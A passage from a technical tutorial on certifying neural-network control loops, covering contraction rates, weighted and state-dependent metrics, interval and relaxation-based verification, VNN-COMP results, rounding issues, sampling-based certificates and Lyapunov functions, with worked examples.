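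For a nonlinear loop, the matrix is the Jacobian DF of the vector field, which varies with the state. It differs from the previous section's J, the Jacobian of the flow map, which takes a simulation to compute. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories*, give a short proof that if μ(DF) ≤ c throughout a convex region, the distance between any two trajectories that stay in the region is at most exp(ct) times its initial value. By the mean value theorem, F(x) − F(x′) equals a weighted average of Jacobians in the region applied to x − x′. The logarithmic norm of a weighted average is at most the largest logarithmic norm among the matrices averaged, so it is also at most c, and Grönwall's inequality then gives the exponential bound.

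Once DF is available, this takes about as much computation as finding L, one eigenvalue problem per state, and the result is never worse. For the linear loop, δ rises to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten million times larger. But the rate is +1, so the bound still grows with time although the loop is stable. *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?* (2022) has a proof that μ(A) is the smallest rate for which exp(μt) bounds the growth from time zero onwards. A better rate therefore requires a constant in front of the exponential or a different measure of distance.

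### Weighted norms

A matrix's logarithmic norm depends on the vector norm used. One six-by-six example in *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?* has a logarithmic norm of −4.5 when length is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, −4.24 with Euclidean length, and −3 with the maximum norm. All three are negative, so each proves decay. For the linear loop, the sum and maximum norms both give +3, which is worse than the Euclidean +1.

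Rescaling a coordinate works better. Let z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 4x₂, so that a displacement of the second coordinate counts four times as much. The loop becomes

dz₁/dt = −z₁ + z₂, dz₂/dt = −z₂.

The coupling has fallen from 4 to 1, and the logarithmic norm is −0.5. Weighted lengths now shrink steadily. A vector's weighted length is at least its Euclidean length and at most four times that, so for the original coordinates

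|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ 4 exp(−0.5t) |x(0) − x′(0)|.

The right-hand side is largest at the start, where the factor is 4. Hence δ = 0.05/4 = 0.0125, with no horizon at all.

Any symmetric matrix P with positive eigenvalues defines a weighted length √(vᵀPv). Harapanahalli and Coogan state the test for a rate c as AᵀP + PA ≤ 2cP, which means that the left side minus the right side has no positive eigenvalue. With P = diag(1, 16) and c = −0.5, the difference is [[−1, 4], [4, −16]], whose eigenvalues are 0 and −17, so the loop passes. For a fixed c, the condition is linear in the entries of P, so standard optimisation software can search for a suitable P. For a nonlinear loop, the same P must pass at every state in the region, and ensuring this takes most of the effort.

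### Four values of δ for one loop

| Method | Limit on growth after time t | Horizon | δ for ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grönwall with a Lipschitz constant | exp(4.24t) | 5 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Euclidean logarithmic norm | exp(t) | 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Second coordinate weighted by 4 | 4 exp(−0.5t) | unlimited | 0.0125 |
| Exact solution | never above 1.57 | unlimited | 0.032 |

Grönwall's bound is so loose because it counts sideways motion as growth. The displacement with the highest relative speed points along (−0.23, 0.97), and its velocity is 4.24 times its length. That velocity is mostly sideways, and the displacement is getting shorter at that moment, at a rate of 1.89.

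The Euclidean logarithmic norm measures only lengthening, but the bound it gives assumes the worst rate at all times. A displacement at an angle θ to the first axis lengthens at rate −1 + 2 sin 2θ, which is positive between 15 and 75 degrees and reaches its maximum of 1 only at 45. The loop turns displacements towards the first axis, so each crosses this sector at most once, in at most 0.87 units of time. In the worst case, the displacement starts at 75 degrees and is 1.57 times as long when it leaves the sector at 15. Its growth would match the bound exp(t) only if it stayed at 45 degrees for the whole run.

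With the weighted norm, the loss comes from converting between weighted and unweighted lengths. The factor of 4 covers the case where a displacement entirely in the second coordinate instantly becomes a displacement of the same weighted length in the first. In the closed loop, this transfer takes time and both coordinates decay meanwhile, so a displacement that starts in the second coordinate alone never grows beyond 1.52 times its initial length.

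A weight smaller than 4 can give a larger δ. Any weight w above 1 gives a rate of −1 + 2/w and a factor of w. At w = 2, δ is 0.025, twice the value in the table, but the rate is zero, so the bound no longer implies that the separation decays to zero. At w = 8, the rate improves to −0.75 and δ falls to 0.00625. Any weighted Euclidean norm that rules out growth for all time on this loop has a factor of at least 2, even if it mixes the coordinates.

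Two bounds on the same separation can also be combined by taking the smaller one at each moment. Here exp(t) is smaller than 4 exp(−0.5t) until t = 0.92, when both equal 2.52. Using the first bound until then and the second afterwards gives δ = 0.0198 for all time.

The logarithmic norm also bounds the stretch factor between recorded instants, which the flow-map method did not cover. Suppose a simulation records the linear loop's stretch factor every 0.1 units of time up to T = 5. The largest recorded value is 1.57. Between two recordings, a separation can grow by a factor of at most exp(0.1), or 1.105, so the stretch factor never exceeds 1.74. This makes δ = 0.0287 safe, which is within about 10% of the exact answer. A nonlinear loop would still require a bound on the recorded stretch factors over every starting state.

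### The running example

With one coordinate, the logarithmic norm of DF is simply the slope of the vector field. In the running example the slope is 1 − 2/cosh²(x), which rises with distance from 0, so for |x| up to 0.5 it is at most −0.573. The state also moves inwards at both ends of this interval, at a speed of 0.42, so no trajectory leaves. The interval is an invariant set, and any two trajectories that start in it satisfy

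d(t) ≤ exp(−0.573t) d(0)

for all time. Therefore δ = ε, and no certificate can do better. A displacement of 0.05 has shrunk below 0.003 after five units of time.

The slope is only −0.12 at |x| = 0.8 and reaches zero at |x| = 0.881. Up to that point δ = ε still holds, but without a guaranteed rate of decay. Beyond it the slope is positive and neighbouring trajectories separate at first. Every trajectory that starts at |x| up to 1.915 still returns to 0, so the loop contracts on less than half of its region of attraction.

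Certificates are still possible further out. For |x| up to 1.5 the slope is at most 0.639, and no trajectory stays beyond |x| = 0.881 for long. Starting from 1.5, the state takes 1.40 units of time to reach 0.881, during which a separation grows by a factor of at most exp(0.639 × 1.40), about 2.45. After that it cannot grow, so δ is about 0.020 for all time. Applying the rate 0.639 for the whole run would give δ = 0.002 over a horizon of 5, and less over longer ones.

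This is a simple case of a theorem in *Contracting dynamical systems in Banach spaces* (2021), which lets the rate bound vary with time and replaces ct with the integral of the rate. *Delta*, a web page on error bounds for simulated trajectories, likewise recommends computing the rate separately for the part of the region that the state occupies in each time interval.

### Metrics that vary with the state

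A constant weight is useless with one coordinate, because it multiplies the initial and final separations equally. A weight that varies with the state can help. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, who train a controller together with such a weighting, use a matrix M(x) that gives the weighted length of a small displacement at x. The distance between two states is then the length of the shortest path between them in the region. The loop contracts at rate c if

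M·DF + DFᵀ·M + Ṁ + 2cM ≤ 0

at every state of the region, where Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the flow. M is then a contraction metric. Sharma, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2024), in *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics*, describe the squared weighted length as a differential counterpart of a Lyapunov function.

Suppose the eigenvalues of M(x) stay between two positive numbers a and b, and the line segment between the two starting states lies in the region. Then the Euclidean distance between the trajectories at time t is at most √(b/a) · exp(−ct) times the initial distance. The constant weighting of the linear loop is the special case with a = 1 and b = 16.

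For the running example, a good metric follows from the earlier observation that the gap between neighbouring trajectories changes in proportion to their speed. The metric keeps displacements at their ordinary length for |x| up to 0.881, where the speed peaks at 0.533, and multiplies those further out by 0.533 divided by the local speed. There the growing gap and the falling weight cancel, so weighted distances never increase. At |x| = 1.5 the speed is 0.310 and the weight is 1.72. This gives δ = 0.05/1.72 = 0.029 for every pair of starts with |x| up to 1.5, for all time, and recovers what was lost by using a single rate for the outer part.

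Extending the region to 1.9 raises the largest weight to 43 and lowers δ to 0.0012. Closer to the unstable equilibrium at 1.915, the speed approaches zero, the weight grows without limit, and δ approaches zero.

### Why the rate is tied to its region

The proof of the bound uses the Jacobian at states between the two trajectories at each moment. If either trajectory leaves the region where the logarithmic norm was bounded, the inequality no longer applies and the exponential bound may fail from then on. This did not matter for |x| up to 0.5, because that interval is invariant, but the dynamics can be contracting on a region that is not invariant.

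Suppose the plant in the running example has an additional steady drift of 0.6:

dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x) + 0.6.

Adding a constant drift does not change the slope, so the contraction rate for |x| up to 0.5 is still −0.573. However, the neuron's net pull towards 0 is never more than 0.533, which is less than the drift, so every state in the interval leaves through the right-hand end and then grows without limit. Two trajectories that start at 0.49 and 0.50 approach each other until they pass 0.881, then separate. When the leading one reaches 3, they are about 0.09 apart, nine times their initial separation. Checking only the slope on the interval would therefore wrongly certify that the gap always shrinks.

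One remedy is to prove that the region is invariant. Another needs only one simulated trajectory and relies on a 1998 theorem by Lohmiller and Slotine, restated in *A Tutorial on Incremental Stability Analysis using Contraction Theory* (Jouffroy and Fossen, 2010). If a ball of constant radius in the metric, centred on a given trajectory, stays inside a contraction region, every trajectory that starts in the ball remains there and converges to the one at the centre. Inside the ball, a disturbed trajectory's distance from the centre only shrinks, so it cannot leave the ball or the region around it.

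The drifting loop passes this test for a limited time. A trajectory from 0.3 takes about 0.59 units of time to reach 0.45, and until then a ball of radius 0.05 around it fits inside the interval. So δ = ε = 0.05 is correct over a horizon of 0.58, but the rate of −0.573 does not establish this for longer horizons. When the rate is positive, the ball must grow accordingly, and the enlarged ball must fit inside the interval.

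Choosing the region still depends partly on judgment. *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, by Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, lists sharper rates and the mapping of contraction domains as a first priority for future research.

### Comparing with one known trajectory

The bounds above cover any two trajectories in the region. When one trajectory is known in advance, Harapanahalli and Coogan get a tighter bound by replacing the straight line between the two states with a path that changes one coordinate at a time. Along each piece of the path, the coordinates that have not yet changed keep their known values, which narrows the range of possible Jacobian entries.

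For the loop dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −3x₂ on the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, the ordinary Jacobian is [[−1 + x₂, x₁], [0, −3]]. Its logarithmic norm reaches +0.08 at the corner (1, 1). When each trajectory is compared with the equilibrium at 0 along the coordinate path, x₂ stays at 0 while x₁ changes, so the first entry is exactly −1 and the largest logarithmic norm is −0.88. Because the square is invariant, every trajectory in it approaches the equilibrium at an exponential rate of at least 0.88, although neighbouring trajectories near the corner can briefly separate from each other.

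Bullo and colleagues apply the method to a robot arm and obtain significantly tighter limits on the states the arm can reach than the straight-line method gives. However, the guarantee applies to one nominal trajectory, so certifying many starting states requires a new calculation for each.

### Loops that run in steps

Most learned controllers act at fixed intervals, and in discrete time the Jacobian of the one-step rule replaces DF. If this Jacobian stretches displacements by at most a factor ρ throughout a convex region, the distance between two trajectories grows by at most a factor ρ^k after k steps, as long as both stay in the region. A value of ρ below 1 means contraction, so no separate logarithmic norm is needed. The choice of weights matters as much as in continuous time.

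The pendulum of the previous section shows this, because its state combines an angle with an angular velocity. If the torque does not react to the displacement, one step lengthens a displacement by a factor of up to 1.478 in the Euclidean norm, and twenty steps by up to 1.478²⁰, or about 2,500. Multiplying the angle by 3.87, the square root of 15, before taking the norm lowers the one-step factor to 1.213. The factor for twenty steps is then 48, and converting between the norms multiplies it by another 3.87, for a total of about 185. Following the update equations through all twenty steps gave a limit of 98.

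These figures leave out changes in the trained network's torque. Each step adds 0.15 times the change in torque to the angular velocity, so a bound for the real controller also needs a limit on how steeply the network's torque varies at every state the pendulum can reach.

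## Proving the bound for every state in a region

Both derivations of δ need the maximum over a region of either the stretch factor or the logarithmic norm. Sampling states gives only a lower bound on that maximum, but a certificate needs an upper bound. To get one, we have to compute with whole sets of states at once.

### What samples miss

The thin layer that a grid missed in the flow map has a counterpart inside the controller, and a very small network can contain one. Suppose that we add three rectified linear units to the single neuron of the running example:

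u = −2 tanh(x) + 800 [r(x − 0.302) − 2r(x − 0.3025) + r(x − 0.303)], with r(z) = max(0, z).

The new terms form a spike 0.001 wide and 0.4 high and are zero everywhere else. Three successive layers with weights of about 9.3 produce the factor of 800, so a factor this large is not unusual.

The slope of the vector field is at most −0.573 at every multiple of 0.01 between −0.5 and 0.5, but it is about +799 on the left side of the spike, which lies between two of these points. An analyst who checks only the multiples of 0.01 would therefore wrongly conclude that the loop contracts. The inward speed near the spike is only 0.285, so the spike reverses the motion and creates a new stable equilibrium near 0.3026. A trajectory that starts at 0.303 converges to this equilibrium instead of to 0, where a trajectory from 0.302 ends.

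Simulation would reveal this spike, because every trajectory coming from the right runs into it. With more dimensions, most trajectories can pass around a spike. In ten dimensions, a spike one tenth as wide as the region along every axis fills one ten-billionth of the region's volume.

Samples can prove a bound for every state in a region if we also know a limit on how fast the sampled quantity can change. Without the spike, the slope of the running example's vector field changes by at most 1.54 per unit of x. Eleven samples spaced 0.1 apart put every state in [−0.5, 0.5] within 0.05 of a sample. The largest sampled slope is −0.573, so the slope never exceeds −0.573 + 0.05 × 1.54, or −0.496, anywhere in the interval. The same spacing in ten dimensions takes 11¹⁰ samples, about 26 billion, and we still have to prove the limit on the rate of change.

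### Products of layer norms

The proof that needs the least computation multiplies the norms of the layers' weight matrices. The product is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network because tanh and the rectified linear unit never enlarge the difference between two inputs. This requires one norm calculation per layer, regardless of the region.

The product of the layer norms is a tight bound only if each layer's most stretched output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Otherwise it is too large, and the error multiplies with depth. For example, a network that feeds x to two identical rectified units and subtracts one output from the other always outputs zero, but its two layers each have norm √2, so the product is 2.

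The pendulum calculation lacked a limit on how steeply the trained network's torque varies. The product of the layer norms can serve as that limit. If the network has three layers, each of norm 5, the product is 125. With the earlier factor of 0.15 between torque and angular velocity, one step could then lengthen a displacement by a factor of about 20. Over twenty steps this compounds to a factor of more than 10²⁶, which makes δ useless.

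Like any Lipschitz constant, the product has no sign, so it can never prove contraction for a plant that is unstable without its controller.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic keeps the signs. It replaces each number in a calculation with a range, and each operation with a rule that returns a range containing every possible result. The final range therefore contains every possible output. For a network, this takes about as much computation as evaluating it twice.

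The slope of the running example's vector field can be written as 1 − 2(1 − tanh²(x)). For x in [−0.5, 0.5], the calculation goes as follows:

1. tanh(x) lies in [−0.462, 0.462].
2. Its square lies in [0, 0.214].
3. 1 minus the square lies in [0.786, 1].
4. The slope lies in [−1, −0.573].

The upper end matches the rate found earlier by calculus. It proves contraction at every state in the interval, and computing it took four operations.

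This range is exact because x enters the calculation only once. When a variable appears twice, interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as independent, which is known as the dependency problem. For example, x appears twice in the velocity, x − 2 tanh(x). For x between 0.5 and 1, the first term lies in [0.5, 1] and 2 tanh(x) lies in [0.924, 1.523], so the computed range is [−1.023, 0.076]. The upper end comes from using x = 1 in the first term and x = 0.5 in the second. In fact the velocity stays between −0.533 and −0.424, so every state in the interval moves inwards.

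### Loose bound or false property?

A positive upper end can mean that the bound is loose or that the property is false, and each case needs a different remedy. The velocity bound on [0.5, 1] is loose. If we split the interval at 0.75, the upper ends become −0.174 and −0.270, and the proof succeeds.

For x in [−1, 1], the same four steps put the slope in [−1, 0.160]. Splitting the interval into smaller pieces cannot bring the upper bound below 0.160, because the actual slope at x = 1 is 0.160. Contraction fails at that point, so no verifier can prove it for the whole interval.

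Two checks usually distinguish a real violation from a loose bound. The first is to evaluate the property at the suspicious state, since one confirmed violation proves that the property fails. The second is to look at the lower end of the range on a small piece. On [0.9, 1] the slope lies in [0.026, 0.160], so contraction fails at every state in that piece. If the upper end keeps falling as the pieces shrink and a search finds no violation, the bound is probably loose.

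The slope is exactly zero at |x| = 0.881, so even a tiny rounding error can change whether a program accepts the interval that ends there. Certifying a slightly smaller region avoids the problem.

A good controller can fail the contraction property. Both loops in the previous section had a certificate under a different metric, so after a confirmed violation it makes sense to change the metric or the region.

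### Linear relaxations

A linear relaxation replaces each activation function with two straight lines, one above it and one below it over the range of inputs the neuron can receive. Substituting these lines layer by layer gives two linear functions of the original input that enclose the network's output. The extremes of a linear function over a box are easy to find. The bound is sound because the true activation always lies between its two lines. The gap between the lines makes the bound loose, and this gap widens with the input range.

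Between 0.5 and 1, tanh lies above its chord and below its tangent at 0.75. Both lines depend on the same x as the drift term, so the two occurrences of x partly cancel. The table compares the resulting range with the others.

| Method | Range of x − 2 tanh(x) for x in [0.5, 1] |
|---|---|
| Value at the midpoint and a Lipschitz constant of 3 | [−1.270, 0.230] |
| Interval arithmetic | [−1.023, 0.076] |
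| Interval arithmetic on two halves | [−0.773, −0.174] |
| Linear relaxation | [−0.569, −0.424] |
| True range | [−0.533, −0.424] |

Keeping this link to the input matters even more when a proof covers many steps of the loop. If a computer reads the running example's state every 0.1 units of time, one step takes x to about 1.105x − 0.210 tanh(x). The interval [−0.5, 0.5] shrinks to [−0.455, 0.455]. Interval arithmetic instead returns [−0.650, 0.650], and after six steps its range extends past the unstable equilibria at ±1.915, so the method can no longer rule out divergence. A relaxation that replaces tanh(x) with 0.924x, with an error of at most 0.0142, returns about [−0.458, 0.458] for the first step.

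If a rectified unit's input may have either sign, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier α,β-CROWN tunes its bounds by gradient ascent. The bounds stay sound even if the tuning stops early, because every slope it tries is valid.

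Linear relaxation takes more computation than interval arithmetic because bounding each layer requires a pass back to the input, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Other tools propagate a shape through the network, such as a zonotope (a symmetric polytope built by adding line segments), or use polynomial bounds, which are tighter than linear ones but slower to compute.

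### Branch-and-bound and exact solvers

Branch-and-bound automates the splitting used above. It computes a bound over the whole region and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise, it splits the region and repeats the test on each piece. The proof is complete when every piece passes, because together the pieces cover the region.

The number of pieces needed depends on how narrowly the property holds. In the running example, interval arithmetic proves inward motion on a piece [a, b] if b is less than 2 tanh(a), so pieces must be shorter where the speed is lower. Seven pieces cover the states from 0.1 to 1.9, but no finite number can extend the proof to 1.915, where the speed is zero. The number of pieces also grows with dimension. In ten dimensions, halving the range of every coordinate once makes 1,024 pieces.

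Networks with many inputs need a different kind of split. A rectified unit is linear when its input is positive and when it is negative, so a program can split on that sign. If the inputs to k units can take either sign within the region, there are at most 2^k cases, and the network is linear in each. For 40 such units, the limit is about a trillion cases, although good bounds usually eliminate most of them early.

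Mixed-integer solvers write the same choice into an optimisation problem. For a unit with input z between l < 0 and u > 0 and output y, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The solver then finds the exact maximum of the output. Tighter bounds l and u speed up the search, so α,β-CROWN computes them by linear relaxation before it passes smaller networks to such a solver.

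Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers treat the choice of signs as a logic problem. They search for a state that violates the property by trying combinations of signs and checking each one with linear arithmetic. When a combination proves impossible, the solver records the reason and skips every later combination that is impossible for the same reason. If it rules out every combination, no violation exists. NeuralSAT, another competition entrant, combines this search with approximate bounds.

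Both kinds of solver are exact for ReLU networks, apart from rounding, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of undecided units. A tanh network is not piecewise linear, so the solver must enclose each curve between bounds and may need further splits.

### Training a controller together with its proof

The tools above give a range for each entry of the Jacobian. To prove contraction in several dimensions, we need the largest logarithmic norm of any matrix within those ranges. Checking every combination of extreme entries would mean checking 2^(n²) matrices for n state variables, which is more than 10³⁰ for n = 10.

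Harapanahalli and colleagues use a theorem by Jiri Rohn that reduces the number of corners to check to 2^n. The Euclidean logarithmic norm of A is the largest value of vᵀAv over vectors v of length 1. For a given v, the worst value of each entry of A depends only on the signs of two components of v, so checking each pattern of signs is enough. For the earlier loop with Jacobian [[−1 + x₂, x₁], [0, −3]] on the square, checking four sign patterns instead of 16 corners gives the exact maximum of +0.08.

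The order of operations also matters because of the dependency problem. The standard contraction condition for a metric M = ΘᵀΘ multiplies out terms that contain Θ several times. Harapanahalli and colleagues factor it into an algebraically equal form in which related terms combine before the last multiplication. In their one-coordinate example, the standard form gives a range of [−5.75, 1.5], which does not prove contraction, while the factored form gives [−5, 0], which does.

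Their training procedure uses the proved upper bound as part of the loss. When the loss reaches zero, the controller and the metric are certified for the whole region without separate verification. They demonstrated it on one system, a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables and four control inputs. The controller and the metric were networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. Training enlarged the region in 100 stages and divided each stage into 100 parts, with 1,024 sign patterns to check in each part.

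The final region covers positions up to 10 units and speeds up to 5 units along each axis, with roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. Within the region, the loop contracts at a rate of 0.1, and converting between metric and Euclidean distance introduces a factor of at most √50, about 7.07. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore gives a δ of about 0.007, in a norm that combines positions, speeds, thrust and angles.

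That δ holds only while the trajectories and the shortest path between them stay in the region, and the certificate does not prove that they will. Some of the 100 simulated trajectories left the region and came back, which is encouraging but is only evidence from samples. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave bounds on the control inputs to future work. The number of sign patterns doubles with each state variable, so the same check with 30 variables would need about a billion patterns per part.

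### Results from the verification competitions

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which tools must prove or refute stated properties of neural networks within a time limit. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. Four of the benchmarks concern control. Cersyve combines controller, plant and safety certificate in one network, and tools must determine whether the certified set is invariant and respects the safety constraints. LSNC-ReLU concerns the Lyapunov stability of a quadrotor controller. ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks that produce collision-avoidance advice for aircraft. The fourth benchmark, on adaptive cruise control, was new in 2026.

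The table shows how many tools settled every instance. The 2025 column comes from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and uses its scoring with a small numerical tolerance.

| Benchmark | Instances | 2025 (7 tools) | 2026 (13 tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 80 | 1 | 2 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 3 | 3 |
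| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | not included | 1 |

α,β-CROWN settled every instance in all four benchmarks and won both years. On LSNC-ReLU, which its own team proposed, the only other tool to prove anything in 2026 was Vibecheck. NNV and PyRAT found some of the counterexamples but completed none of the 68 proofs.

These problems are small, with between two and six state variables in Cersyve and 275 parameters in the LSNC-ReLU network. The difficulty of verification seems to depend more on the number of inputs than on the number of parameters. In 2026, nine tools settled all 60 instances of a benchmark for an image-based aircraft taxiing controller, with 203,000 parameters but only four inputs. On a set of image classifiers chosen to be difficult, the best tool settled 38 of 60.

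The plant model still limits what these proofs cover. LSNC-ReLU replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small network trained to approximate its dynamics, so a proof does not apply to the quadrotor itself until someone bounds the approximation error. The ACAS Xu properties concern only the network's output for given inputs, not the aircraft's motion over time. ARCH-COMP, a separate annual competition, has a category for neural controllers in closed loop with a plant, where a tool must track the set of reachable states.

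One tool in the competition, SobolBox, treats sampling as proof. It samples the inputs, searches for the extremes of the output and reports that a property holds if the extremes it found are safe. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025, it gave 55 wrong answers when the judges accepted only exact counterexamples, and 437 when they allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The 2026 version gave two wrong answers.

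Verifiers that aim for proofs also have bugs. In the regular track of 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most of the errors came from one early prototype, but NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, which a language model wrote for its developers in two months, had none. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that others can check, which would reduce the need to trust the tool itself.

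### Rounding and the deployed program

Most verification methods model computation with real numbers, but controllers use rounded ones. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues specified which software would be used to judge counterexamples. A counterexample that violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ still earned full points, but it did not count against a tool that had proved the property.

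This compromise presumably explains a contradiction in the adaptive cruise control results. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, but the benchmark has only 50 instances, so at least one must have counted as both proved and refuted.

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of soundness for calculations on a CPU. Without such rounding, the certificate needs a margin larger than the rounding error. For the quadrotor, an error of 0.001 in the computed bound would lower the proved contraction rate only from 0.1 to 0.099, but when a bound exactly equals the threshold, any error could invalidate the proof.

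The deployed program can differ from the verified network even if the verifier handles rounding carefully. Suppose an engineer stores the running example's output in steps of 0.01 to save memory. Between steps the output is constant, so neighbouring states separate at rate 1, just as they do without a controller. Near 0 the output rounds to zero, so the equilibrium becomes unstable. The state then stays within a few thousandths of 0, which may be acceptable, but the contraction proof no longer applies.

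One way to recover a guarantee is to verify the rounded program itself. Another is to treat the difference between the two programs, here at most 0.005, as a continuing disturbance, which requires a different certificate from the one for a single displacement.

### Probabilistic certificates from trajectories

Simulation can run the deployed program directly, and it can support a guarantee of a different kind. An analyst draws starting states and displacements at random from a chosen distribution, runs each pair, and checks whether the separation stays below ε. If all N independent runs pass, the failure probability for a new draw from the same distribution is at most η, with confidence 1 − β, provided that

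N ≥ ln(1/β) / −ln(1 − η).

If the failure probability were greater than η, each run would pass with probability less than 1 − η, so all N would pass with probability less than (1 − η)^N. The formula sets N large enough to make that at most β. For β = one in a million, this takes 1,375 runs when η = 1% and about 13,800 when η = 0.1%. The number of runs does not depend on the dimension of the state or the size of the network, which is the method's main advantage.

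The formula applies if the analyst fixed δ and ε before the runs, or if the runs determine a single number, such as the largest separation seen. A certificate with many adjustable parameters can fit the runs it was trained on without holding elsewhere. The simplest remedy is to train it on one set of runs and test it on a fresh set, where the formula applies again.

NNV and its successor n2v offer a related method, conformal prediction, which sets an error limit from the ranked errors on sampled inputs. NNV's developers say that this method scales better to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

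The failure probability is taken over random draws of a start and a displacement, so a bound of 1% does not mean that every start is 99% safe or that the controller will work 99% of the time in use. For the spiked controller, if starts are uniform on [−0.5, 0.5] and displacements are uniform up to 0.001 in either direction, about one in 2,000 pairs of original and displaced starts lies on opposite sides of the dividing point near 0.3024 and ends 0.3 apart. A test with 1,375 runs has an even chance of missing all such pairs. If it does, it will correctly certify a failure probability below 1%, although no δ covers every start in the interval for ε = 0.05. The 1% bound does not protect against an adversary who can choose a start next to the spike.

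## Guarantees for all time: Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

Each simulation ends after a finite time, so simulations cannot show what a control loop does afterwards, however many are run. A Lyapunov function can show this without simulating any trajectories. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else in a region, and decreasing along every trajectory there, like the energy of a pendulum as friction brings it to rest.

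### From V to δ

V gives a δ for any ε small enough that the ε-ball around the target lies in the region where V decreases. Let m be the smallest value of V on the sphere of radius ε around the target, and let δ be small enough that V is below m everywhere in the δ-ball. A trajectory that starts in the δ-ball has V below m, and V never rises along it. The trajectory therefore can't reach the sphere, where V is at least m, so it stays within ε of the target for all time.

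The function V = x₁² + 4x₂² has a minimum of ε² on the sphere of radius ε, at (±ε, 0), and a maximum of 4δ² in the ball of radius δ, at (0, ±δ). Setting these two values equal gives δ = ε/2.

This V works for the linear loop used earlier, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 4x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂. Its rate of change is −2(x₁ − 2x₂)², which is never positive but is zero wherever x₁ = 2x₂. Since V never increases, it guarantees a δ, which for ε = 0.05 is 0.025, the same value as the norm with weight 2 gives. Proving convergence directly requires a V that strictly decreases away from the origin, such as V = x₁² + 5x₂², which gives a slightly smaller δ of 0.022.

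For a neural V, the two extreme values are harder to find, but bounds on V can replace them. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|², where the network G scales every distance by a factor between μ and ν. V then lies between μ²|x|²/2 and ν²|x|²/2, which gives δ = (μ/ν)ε. The paper's usual setting, μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, fixes δ at ε/4 before training, but one must still prove that V decreases.

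In discrete time a trajectory can jump over the sphere, so m has to be the smallest value of V over all states outside the ε-ball that the loop can reach in one step from inside it.

### The running example

For the single neuron, dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x), the function V = x² changes at rate 2x(x − 2 tanh(x)), which is negative for every x between −1.915 and 1.915 except 0. This proves that the whole interval between the two unstable equilibria is a region of attraction, while the contraction argument covered only points within 0.881 of 0. Since V depends only on the distance from 0, δ = ε for every ε up to 1.915.

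V certifies a larger region than contraction does because its condition is weaker. Contraction requires every pair of neighbours to approach each other, whereas V requires only that each state approach the target. The trajectories from 1.8 and 1.9 both approach the target even while they separate from each other, so the δ from a Lyapunov function limits only the distance to the target.

V can still give a useful δ for a start away from the target, if the claim is that the disturbed state also reaches the target. A sublevel set of V contains all states where V is at most some constant c. If V decreases throughout this set and the set does not touch the edge of the region, no trajectory leaves it, so a start displaced within the set still reaches the target. For a start at 1.5, this allows displacements of up to 0.415. In many dimensions the distance to the edge of the set is hard to compute,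 but if V has Lipschitz constant γ, then (c − V(s))/γ is a safe δ for a start s. With c = 3.667 and γ = 3.83, this gives 0.37 at 1.5.

The guaranteed convergence rate can be much slower than the actual one. The state moves inwards slowly near the unstable equilibrium, so the best exponential rate provable with V = x² for the interval up to 1.9 is 0.0066. At that rate, the state would take 105 units of time to halve its distance from 0, but from 1.9 it actually takes less than 5.5.

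### From a proposed V to a certified region

Nobody has a general formula for V, so most recent methods train it as a network alongside the controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's procedure is typical:

1. Propose a controller and a V. They first train the controller to copy a linear quadratic regulator, a classical controller that is optimal for a linear approximation of the dynamics. Then they train V to suit this controller, and finally train the two together. Joint training from random weights often fails.
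2. Check over a whole region X that V is positive and that it decreases. They divide X into boxes and use a mixed-integer solver to bound the largest value of V(next state) − V(state) in each. A box passes if the bound is negative. Their form of V is positive by construction, so only the decrease needs checking.
3. Where the check fails, search for counterexamples. A cheap way is to start from random states and climb the gradient of V(next state) − V(state). The same search also runs during training, before the solver sees the networks.
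4. Add the counterexamples to the training data, retrain, and return to the second step.
5. Once every box passes, find the largest sublevel set of V that stays inside X. In discrete time, they enlarge X until it contains every state reachable in one step from X, and let c* be the smallest value of V in the added part. For any c below c*, the states with V < c form a certified region of attraction, apart from a gap at the target discussed below.

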